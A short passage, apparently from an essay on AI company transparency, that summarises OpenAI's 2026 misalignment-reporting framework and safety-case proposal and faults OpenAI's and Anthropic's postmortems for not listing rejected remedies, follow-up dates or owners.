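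In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, along with six reports from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule could delay recovery until at least some diagnosis is done. These are early guidelines, and OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

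Neither OpenAI's published plan of action nor Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem lists the remedies the company rejected or gives dates for checking whether the ones it adopted worked. The postmortem also doesn't say who is responsible for the changes it promises. Both companies may keep this information internally, and there are good reasons not to publish employees' names. But publishing the date of the next check would reveal no trade secrets, and customers would know when to ask for the results.
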